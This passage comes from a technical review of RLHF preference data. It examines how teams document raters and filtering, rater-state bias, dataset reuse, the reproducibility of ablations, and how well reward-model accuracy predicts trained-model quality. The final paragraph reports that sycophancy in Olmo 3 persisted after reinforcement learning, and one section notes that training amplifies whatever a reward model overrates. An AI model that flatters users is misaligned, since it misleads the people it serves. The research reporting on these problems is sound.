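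The audit provides only indirect evidence about preference data. Just 353 of the tasks (13%) involved comparing or ranking items, and these include evaluations of finished models. The audit does not cover reports that companies publish on their own sites. Its keyword search also favours papers that emphasise annotation, so the true reporting rates across ACL venues may be lower.

### What model reports disclose

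Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent human datasets he knows of are in NVIDIA's HelpSteer series.

*Decoding Alignment*, by Ilias Chalkidis, uses ten questions to review the public documents on GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. The documents mostly describe the form of the labels and how developers used them in training, with few details about how developers chose and trained raters, selected prompts or filtered data. Chalkidis criticises recent documents for not disclosing how developers collect human feedback. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec describing how it wants its models to behave, but Lambert points out that outsiders don't know exactly how OpenAI applies it when collecting data.

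Teams that release their data disclose more about it. The table compares two human-labelled datasets with the preference data that *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes for its open models.

| Report | Who or what judged the responses | What readers can inspect | What the team removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HelpSteer3-Preference* | Over 6,400 people from 77 countries or regions | Guidelines and labels | Pairs whose three closest ratings differed by more than two points |
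| *Omni-Reward* | A small group of PhD students | Written criteria for each item | 23% of samples for vague or overly specific criteria, and 15% for disagreement |
| Ettinger and colleagues | GPT-4.1, or a rule that the larger model's response wins | Finished data and filtering scripts | Chosen responses on unsuitable topics or naming other developers, and chat pairs with very unequal lengths |

The HelpSteer team explains its rule by saying that large disagreement suggests the task was too subjective or raters missed something. The rule therefore removes real differences in taste along with mistakes. For the earlier HelpSteer2 dataset, Wang and colleagues say they set a two-point limit to balance the amount of data against the noise in it, but they report no test of that limit. The newer release includes some pairs that the team left out of its own reward-model training, so other researchers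 can test that exclusion.

*Omni-Reward* is unusually clear about how much data it discarded at each stage. It also reports an alpha of 0.70 alongside the 15% figure, but doesn't state whether the team calculated alpha before or after removing the disputed samples, and removing them would by itself raise it. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports discarding 151 of 972 judgments for incomplete pairs, failed attention checks and "other abnormal annotator behaviors", but doesn't give a separate count for each reason. The last reason depends more on the researchers' judgment than the other two.

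Ettinger and colleagues had no raters to describe, but they list how many prompts came from each source. Some of their choices still rest on evidence that readers can't examine. They capped prompts from WildChat at 35% of the mix, explaining in a footnote, "If you read Wildchat prompts for a month, you would too." They also chose the final model and its length limit partly through "vibe tests", in which staff judged answers informally.

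*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), whose dataset was not built for a particular model, gives the fullest account of raters. It describes 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Their vendor set hourly rates between $28 and $90 according to education and country. The median rater made 67 comparisons over 26 conversations, while one person completed 249 conversations. The paper also prints the exact instructions, which told raters to follow their own opinions instead of a set standard, so readers can tell that the raters served as evidence of people's views, in Coyne's terms.

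### Records that preference datasets usually lack

A description of the raters as a group doesn't show the conditions under which each label was made. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue that stress or distressing material may change what a rater prefers. Testing this would require records that public datasets seldom include.

| Record | Usual availability | What it could help to show |
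|---|---|---|
| Time of each label | Often present | Length of sessions, gaps between labels and changes over time |
| Rater's identity code | Sometimes present | Whether one person's choices drift |
| Content the rater saw earlier | Usually missing | Effects of distressing prompts |
| Time on task, breaks and workload | Usually missing | Effects of fatigue |
| Support available to raters | Usually missing | Whether support reduces any drift |
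| Records of task assignments | Often missing | Whether raters had moved from safety labelling to comparisons |

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use simple arithmetic to show how a small shift could matter. Suppose raters normally split evenly between a comforting reply and a practical one. A fifth of the labels come from raters under strain, who pick the comforting reply 65% of the time. The overall rate becomes

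$$0.8\times 0.50+0.2\times 0.65=0.53$$

A reward model that fits this rate scores the comforting reply log(0.53/0.47) = 0.12 higher than the other. If the starting model is equally likely to write either reply and β is 0.1, the ideal model after RLHF writes the comforting one 77% of the time.

Raters who work under the same conditions may also make similar choices, which reduces the independent information in their labels. With equal groups of n raters and a correlation of ρ within each group, the variance of the average label grows by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. For 1,000 raters in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 20.9, so their labels are as informative as those of about 48 independent raters. Estimating this factor requires knowing which raters worked together.

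All these numbers are illustrative. The paper presents a hypothesis without experimental results, and its evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling. Direct evidence about people who compare responses is limited. The hypothesis would be weaker if preferences stayed stable over time after researchers accounted for the topic, the model version and changes to the guidelines. Even then, the records would be useful, because researchers can use identity codes to measure each rater's consistency and timestamps to check whether labels changed when the guidelines did. The records could also help show whether repeated labelling changes a person's preferences, which Lambert lists as an open question.

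### How practices spread between teams

Some teams report copying earlier recipes. Ettinger and colleagues took their decontamination settings from Tülu 3, which flag a test item when at least half of its eight-token sequences also appear in a training item. They also followed earlier work in training for a single pass over the data. *HelpSteer3-Preference* built on its predecessor's guidelines and kept the same number of raters per pair, three to five. Keeping only the three ratings closest to each other goes back at least to HelpSteer2.

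These citations show where a setting came from but not why the team kept it. Coyne notes that technical reports often justify such choices only partly or not at all. The idea that teams keep habitual choices mainly because nobody questions them is an inference, since a team may have tested a setting privately.

Published work also reports dataset reuse. The preference data for Olmo 3 Instruct includes 22,303 prompts from UltraFeedback, which the Olmo team took from the preference data for its previous model. The team generated new responses, so it inherited the choice of prompts but not the original labels. A team that reuses finished pairs also inherits their labels, including any errors, and the effects of any earlier filtering.

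The evidence on vendors comes from one practitioner, Lambert, who writes that the default terms of vendor contracts often forbid the buyer to release the data. Such terms can keep a developer from publishing its data even if it wants to. He describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries, with more data discarded from the early batches than from later ones, and says teams hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. This schedule plausibly leaves little time for controlled comparisons, though that is undocumented. A vendor could also spread the same screening tests and instructions among its customers, but no published evidence shows this happening.

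Lambert adds that many teams new to RLHF avoid collecting human data and use AI feedback or existing reward models instead. If many teams use the same judge, its preferences could spread to all their models, much as reward models built from one base model can share its flaws. How often this happens must also be inferred.

The claim that teams rarely publish null results is also an inference, because nobody can count unpublished experiments. The Olmo 3 team is an exception, since it reported that updating its judge and generators didn't help. The update averaged 55.4 on nine benchmarks, against 55.5 with the older preference data, while the team's final combination of methods scored 60.4. If the team had published only that final score, others might have credited the newer judge and generators. The team also reported that adding more coding prompts lowered coding scores. The OpenAI summarization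 team reported a null result on removing raters, but it is less useful because the team gave no figures.

### Proposals for better documentation

Several proposals would make these choices easier to examine. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Gebru and colleagues proposed a standard set of questions for every dataset. The same year, Bender and Friedman proposed data statements, which describe the people and language behind a dataset. Kunilovskaya and colleagues add a minimum list for human annotation and call for an equivalent for AI models.

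| Proposal | What it asks for | What it would reveal about preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Purpose, contents, collection, cleaning and whether the raw data survives | Which filters the team used, and whether anyone can undo them |
| Data statement | Language varieties and the backgrounds of writers and raters | Whether the raters suit the role the developer gave them |
| Minimum list for human annotation | Recruitment, training, expertise, language proficiency, pay, number of raters and items, raters per item, quality control and guidelines | Whether the team spent its budget on more pairs or more votes, and how it screened raters |
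| Equivalent for AI judges | Exact model and version, prompts, decision rules, handling of context, sampling settings and checks | Whether a change in the labels could come from a new judge or a new prompt |

For subjective tasks, Kunilovskaya and colleagues also recommend reporting annotators' relevant background, such as age, gender, nationality and political orientation. Their audit reports its own AI annotator well, naming the model, printing the full prompt and giving the model's agreement with people for every category.

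A team could follow all these proposals and still leave a design choice untested. The audit, for instance, counts filtering as reported if a paper mentions any filtering, even without saying how much data it removed. For preference data, a more useful report would give the number of pairs removed at each step and the agreement rate before and after. It would also list the cut-offs the team tried and rejected, with their results.

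A record for each label would be the most useful addition. For the landlord letters, it could list each rater's vote separately, with the rater's ID code, the time of the vote, the order in which the letters were shown, the guideline version and any AI suggestion on the screen. If a filter later rejected the pair, the team would mark it with the filter's name and leave it in the release. Other researchers could then compare the filtered data with a random subset of the same size, or majority labels with single votes, without collecting new judgments.

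Such records put raters' privacy at risk. Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn that reporting standards should not lead teams to collect sensitive details they don't need. A log of working hours and distressing content could reveal something about a rater's health even without a name. Developers could keep the most sensitive records private and let approved researchers run tests on them, while releasing votes, guideline versions and rejected pairs to everyone.

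## Whether the ablations can be reproduced and how far they carry

With good records, outsiders can check an experiment by rerunning the same code on the same data, having new people repeat the labelling, or looking for the same effect in another setting. Suppose a team finds that deleting doubtful pairs makes a model write better letters to landlords. The table shows what each check would add.

| Check | What changes | What a matching result would make less likely |
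|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Only the random seed, or nothing | A lucky run or a mistake in the reported numbers |
| New labels | The raters | An effect that depends on one group's tastes or carelessness |
| New setting | The model, dataset or training method | An effect that exists only in the original setup |

### Rerunning the same experiment

PrefCleanBench would take fairly little compute to rerun. Yeh and Li released code for all 13 cleaning methods, and on four Nvidia H200 chips each model took less than two hours of SFT and an hour and a half of DPO. Repeating their main comparison, between majority-vote deletion and no cleaning on four datasets, would mean training eight models, which would take under 28 hours per seed.

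Extra seeds would help because some results look like chance. On HelpSteer2, majority-vote deletion cut the average reward from 6.92 to 4.31 under one training method, CPO, but raised it by 0.07 to 0.39 under the seven others. On UltraFeedback, it raised the reward from 4.04 to 6.51 under another method, ORPO, while no other method gained more than 0.35. With only one run of each, we can't tell whether these large changes come from the training method or from chance. The paper's conference checklist is marked "yes" on error bars, but it cites scores from several reward models, which show whether those models agree but don't measure how much results vary between runs.

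Two papers come close to rerunning the Tülu 3 preference training. Djuhera and colleagues used the Allen Institute's public training code and found that the Tülu 3 preference data raised a Llama model's average score on 14 benchmarks by 3.9 points. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* had measured a gain of 5.8 points from the same data on 11 benchmarks. These results confirm that the finished dataset improves performance, but they don't show how much any single step in making it contributed.

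### How much a score can move by chance

Even without retraining, a model's score depends on which test items the researchers happened to choose. If the model gets a share p of n items right, the 95% interval is roughly

$$p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The table applies this to a score of 70%. The last column gives the margin for the difference between two models tested on separate samples.

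| Test items | Margin for one score | Margin for a difference |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (PrefCleanBench win rates) | ±6.4 points | ±9.0 points |
| 805 (AlpacaEval) | ±3.2 | ±4.5 |
| 1,000 | ±2.8 | ±4.0 |

Most experiments test both models on the same items, which usually shrinks the margin of error on the difference between their scores. If two reward models judge the same 1,000 pairs and exactly one of them is right on 100 of those pairs, the margin is about 2 points instead of 4. Calculating this smaller margin requires the results for each item, not just the two averages.

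Picking the winner from a long list also exaggerates its score. If 13 cleaning methods all had a true win-or-tie rate of 70%, and their sampling errors were independent, the highest score would be about 75% on average in a test with 200 prompts.

A bigger test set does nothing about the randomness of training, which only repeated runs can measure. Let s be the standard deviation between runs and d the true difference between two versions of the data. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

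$$k\approx\frac{16\,s^2}{d^2}$$

runs. Detecting a one-point effect takes about four runs of each version if s is 0.5 points, and 16 if s is 1 point. Three runs of each can reliably detect only differences larger than about 2.3 standard deviations. These figures are slightly too low when the number of runs is small.

The next table applies these checks to some of the main findings on preference data.

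| Finding | Effect | Repeated runs | Could it be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best instead of low-quality chosen responses (*What Matters in Data for DPO?*) | 10.7 points on AlpacaEval | Three seeds | Very unlikely |
| Worst instead of high-quality rejected responses (same paper) | 2.9 points on AlpacaEval | Three seeds | Possibly |
| Scoring responses singly instead of in pairs (*AIR*) | 1.98 points | One score per method, no error bars | Unclear |
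| Majority-vote deletion on UltraFeedback (Yeh and Li) | 0.14 points of reward | None reported | Easily |
| Curation by AI judges alone (*Skywork-Reward-V2*) | 0.1 points | One score per version | Easily |
| Raters with the full set of tools (*Skywork-Reward-V2*) | 3.2 points | One score per version | Unlikely |

Skywork's reward models had a 0.6-point spread before the raters started, which gives a rough scale for judging the effects in the last two rows. The 0.1-point effect is well within that spread, and the 3.2-point effect is well outside it. *AIR* doesn't provide a similar scale for its 1.98-point effect.

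### Repeating the labelling with new people

New raters can change a result even when the code and responses stay the same. In the ReproHum project, laboratories repeat published human evaluations of language systems with new participants, which gives evidence of how often this happens. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports the latest results. It measures the spread between original and repeated scores as a percentage of their average, corrected for small samples. A spread up to about 10 counts as good reproducibility, from 10 to about 30 as medium, and anything higher as poor. Of the 26 evaluations repeated since 2023, 8 had good reproducibility, 13 medium and 5 poor.

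The table shows the six evaluations in the 2025 round.

| What people judged | Original raters | What happened in the repeat |
|---|---|---|
| How informative summaries were | 7 | Nearly identical scores and the same order |
| Which paraphrase was closest in meaning | Unknown | The same order in both of two repeats, with 120 raters each |
| Readability of questions and answers | 5 | Scores 0.6 to 0.9 points lower on a five-point scale, but the same order |
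| Which of two summarizers was better | 4 | One repeat agreed with the original and one disagreed |
| Whether rewritten sentences kept their meaning | 6 | Only 6 of 15 pairs of systems in the same order, and the original's best system came last |
| Whether scientific definitions contained errors | 2 | Error rates of 16%, 33% and 67% became 57%, 51% and 54% |

An ablation tests which version of the data gives the better model, so usually only the order of the scores matters. With the readability scores, for example, comparing a new system's score with an old one from different raters would be misleading, but comparing scores from the same group of raters would still give the right order.

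Belz and colleagues also looked for features associated with better reproducibility. Of the 14 evaluations with at least seven raters, 13 had a spread below 23. Evaluations that compared systems had an average spread of 16, against 23 for those that rated each output separately. This modestly supports asking raters to compare responses, although the evaluations also differed in their tasks and numbers of raters.

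When repeats contradicted each other or the original, the organisers asked several AI models to do the same task. On the scientific definitions, the AI models ranked the systems in the same order as the original raters had. The organisers treat this as a sign that the new raters may have been unusual. It could also mean that the original raters and the AI models made similar mistakes.

An earlier ReproHum study was more reassuring. In *ReproHum #0087-01*, Loakman and Lin (2024) repeated an evaluation in which people ranked three explanations of each of 40 fact-checks by how well they covered the important points. The scores differed slightly from the original ones, but the main conclusions held.

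These repeats probably make reproduction look easier than it usually is, because the original researchers supplied details of their methods. Kunilovskaya and colleagues cite earlier work showing that many papers omit details needed for a full repeat. The 26 evaluations also judged the outputs of finished systems, so they are better evidence about human tests of trained models than about the collection of preference data. A more direct test would collect new labels for the same pairs from different people, retrain the models and check whether the version of the data that originally gave better results still did.

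### Why accuracy is a weak guide to the trained model

Many ablations stop at a reward model's accuracy, so their value depends on how well accuracy predicts the behaviour of a model trained with that reward model. In the simplest case it would predict it perfectly. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality of a response plus random noise, and both follow bell curves. If ρ is the correlation between score and quality, then

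$$\text{accuracy}=\frac12+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

A developer who uses this reward model to pick the best of several responses gets a share ρ of the improvement that perfect scores would give. That share is 59% when the reward model is 70% accurate, 81% at 80% and 95% at 90%.

Real errors are less evenly spread. Two reward models might each misrank 20% of landlord letters, one because it confuses letters of nearly equal quality and the other because it overrates legal threats. Accuracy counts only how many pairs are misranked, so it is the same for both. But training reinforces whatever the reward model overrates, so training against the second will teach the language model to threaten lawsuits.

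Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how much this matters. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each reward model took a turn as the "golden" one, standing in for true human preferences, while the other nine served as imperfect substitutes. This gave 90 combinations. The researchers then optimised a language model against each reward model and calculated

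$$\text{share of gain kept}=\frac{J(\text{trained on substitute})-J(\text{start})}{J(\text{trained on golden})-J(\text{start})}$$

where J is the average score that the golden reward model gives. If training on the golden model raises the score by 2 points and training on a substitute raises it by 1.2, the substitute keeps 60% of the gain.

The rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and this share was 0.75 when the reward models picked the best of several responses, and 0.61 under PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different results. Under PPO, the most accurate reward model led on average to roughly the second-best trained model.

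Matching the test to the intended use helped little. Under PPO, the reward models' accuracy on maths prompts correlated at only 0.15 with performance on maths prompts. Testing the reward models on responses from the language model being trained raised the overall PPO correlation slightly, to 0.65, but lowered the best-of-several correlation to 0.64. Scoring more responses per prompt was a more reliable improvement, and it helped even with the same annotation budget.

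The experiment is limited because its reward models differed only in how many labels the researchers had flipped, and the researchers always used one of these models in place of people. The PPO runs also omitted the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, which makes it easier for training to exploit a reward model's mistakes.

Real reward models show a similar problem. The Skywork team compared 31 open reward models and found that as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, scores on seven newer benchmarks did not consistently improve. For example, the older 27B Skywork model scored higher than InternLM2-20B-Reward on RewardBench (94.3 versus 90.2) but lower on RM-Bench (67.6 versus 72.1).

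The team also used four of its own reward models for reinforcement learning. The table compares their accuracy with the results of training two language models, averaged over four chat benchmarks.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Average of seven benchmarks | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | – | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Older Skywork, 8B | 93.1 | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
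| Older Skywork, 27B | 94.3 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| Newer Skywork, 4B | 93.4 | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| Newer Skywork, 8B | 96.4 | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

RewardBench ranks the older 27B reward model above the newer 4B one, but the newer one produced better language models in both cases. The average of seven benchmarks gives the right order. This is encouraging for ablations that use a broad set of reward-model tests, but the evidence comes from four reward models from one team. The training prompts also came from the team's own preference data, which may have favoured the newer models.

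*AIR* found a larger mismatch under DPO, where the annotator with the much lower RewardBench score produced the better training labels. A gain of a point or two on RewardBench in an ablation is therefore little reason to expect a better language model.

### Results that share their origins

Experiments that agree are less convincing if they all use the same data or related models. The Skywork team found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench either used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or were trained on very similar data. The team concluded that open reward models and preference datasets had made little real progress since September 2024.

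Public datasets overlap in a similar way. When the team trained a reward model on each of dozens of datasets, six of the ten best datasets were mixtures that the Allen Institute had made for its Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 models. The reward models trained on the institute's seven mixtures for those two families all had average scores between 68.1 and 69.4. That agreement is weak evidence about preference data in general, because the mixtures come from closely related recipes.

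A vote among reward models is also weaker evidence when some of them share an origin. Three of the six reward models in Yeh and Li's vote are 27B Gemma 2 models, one of them Skywork's. The table shows what happens if each of the six ranks 80% of pairs correctly, the three Gemma models always vote the same way, and the other mistakes are independent.

| | Wrong labels the majority catches | Right labels it flags by mistake |
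|---|---|---|
| Six independent reward models | 90% | 1.7% |
| Three that always agree and three independent ones | 79% | 9.8% |

The real vote probably lies between these extremes. If it is close to the second row, the filter deletes many more good pairs than one would expect from the number of voters.

The ablations often use the same data and models. *AIR*, *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, PrefCleanBench and the comparison by Djuhera and colleagues all use prompts or pairs from UltraFeedback. The first two start from the same Tülu 3 model. In PrefCleanBench, GPT-4o both cleans data and judges win rates, so its biases can affect the data and the evaluation. If UltraFeedback has an unusual mix of prompts, or GPT-4o is biased towards a certain style, several papers could report the same effect without giving independent evidence for it.

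*AIR* repeats its main experiments with prompts from a second source and Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, and reports consistent results. This makes it less likely that the findings depend on one judge or one set of prompts. A replication by a separate team, starting from a different model, would be a stronger test.

### Other models, sizes and training methods

Most public ablations train models of about 8 billion parameters with one round of DPO, often on labels made by AI. Djuhera and colleagues give the clearest evidence on whether a result on one model of that size holds on another. They trained a Llama and a Qwen model on each of five preference datasets, keeping the training settings fixed. The table shows changes relative to each SFT model.

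| Preference data | Llama, 14-benchmark average | Qwen, 14-benchmark average | Llama, IFEval | Qwen, IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | +3.87 | +3.01 | +7.90 | +9.98 |
| ORPO | +2.00 | +1.97 | −0.80 | +4.96 |
| UltraFeedback | +1.30 | +1.84 | −0.86 | +7.68 |
| HelpSteer | +0.35 | +0.47 | +1.48 | +2.10 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | +0.07 | +1.56 | −2.55 | +2.99 |

Datasets rank almost the same by average score across models, with only the two weakest changing places. But a dataset's effect on a single ability does not transfer well. UltraFeedback improved Qwen's instruction following by almost eight points but slightly lowered Llama's. A developer who mainly wants a model to follow precise instructions can't assume that a dataset will work as it did on someone else's model.

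A reward model's effect in reinforcement learning can also change sign between language models. In Skywork's experiment, the older 8B reward model lowered Llama's average by 1.6 points and raised Qwen's by 5.9. All four reward models still ranked in the same order on both language models, so the ranking carried over better than the size of the benefit.

The evidence on model size covers only a narrow range. In PrefCleanBench, majority-vote deletion raised the average reward on Anthropic-HH by 1.42 points for a 1-billion-parameter Llama and 1.29 for an 8-billion-parameter one. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the gains were 2.71 and 2.16. Both models are small, so these results are a weak basis for predicting how cleaning would affect models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

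Skywork's curated data also worked on other base models. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model trained on it averaged 74.0, compared with 65.8 for another team's reward model of the same size and family. The two teams may have used different training methods as well as different data.

Olmo 3's decline under further SFT suggests that a model's ability relative to its data may matter more than its size. The finding that good chosen responses matter most could weaken as developers start from better models, unless the responses improve too.

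Experiments that start from the same model can still produce conflicting results when their training methods differ. *AIR* tested DPO on pairs whose chosen responses all came from other models and whose rejected responses all came from the model being trained. The trained model averaged 15.9 on three benchmarks, below the SFT model's 16.9 and far below the 29.4 from pairs whose chosen and rejected responses both came from a mix of the two sources. The online DPO in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* also used outside responses as chosen and the model's own as rejected, yet it greatly improved the model.

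One likely reason is that ordinary DPO, unlike the online version, keeps pushing the model away from its old responses even after the model has stopped writing that way. The two papers also used different pairs and benchmarks, so a proper test would train both versions on the same prompts and chosen responses.

Later training doesn't necessarily remove a side effect of the preference data. Blank and colleagues measured sycophancy in Olmo 3 after DPO, and it persisted through reinforcement learning. An ablation that stops after DPO can therefore reveal a problem that remains in the finished model, although this example also comes from a 7-billion-parameter model.
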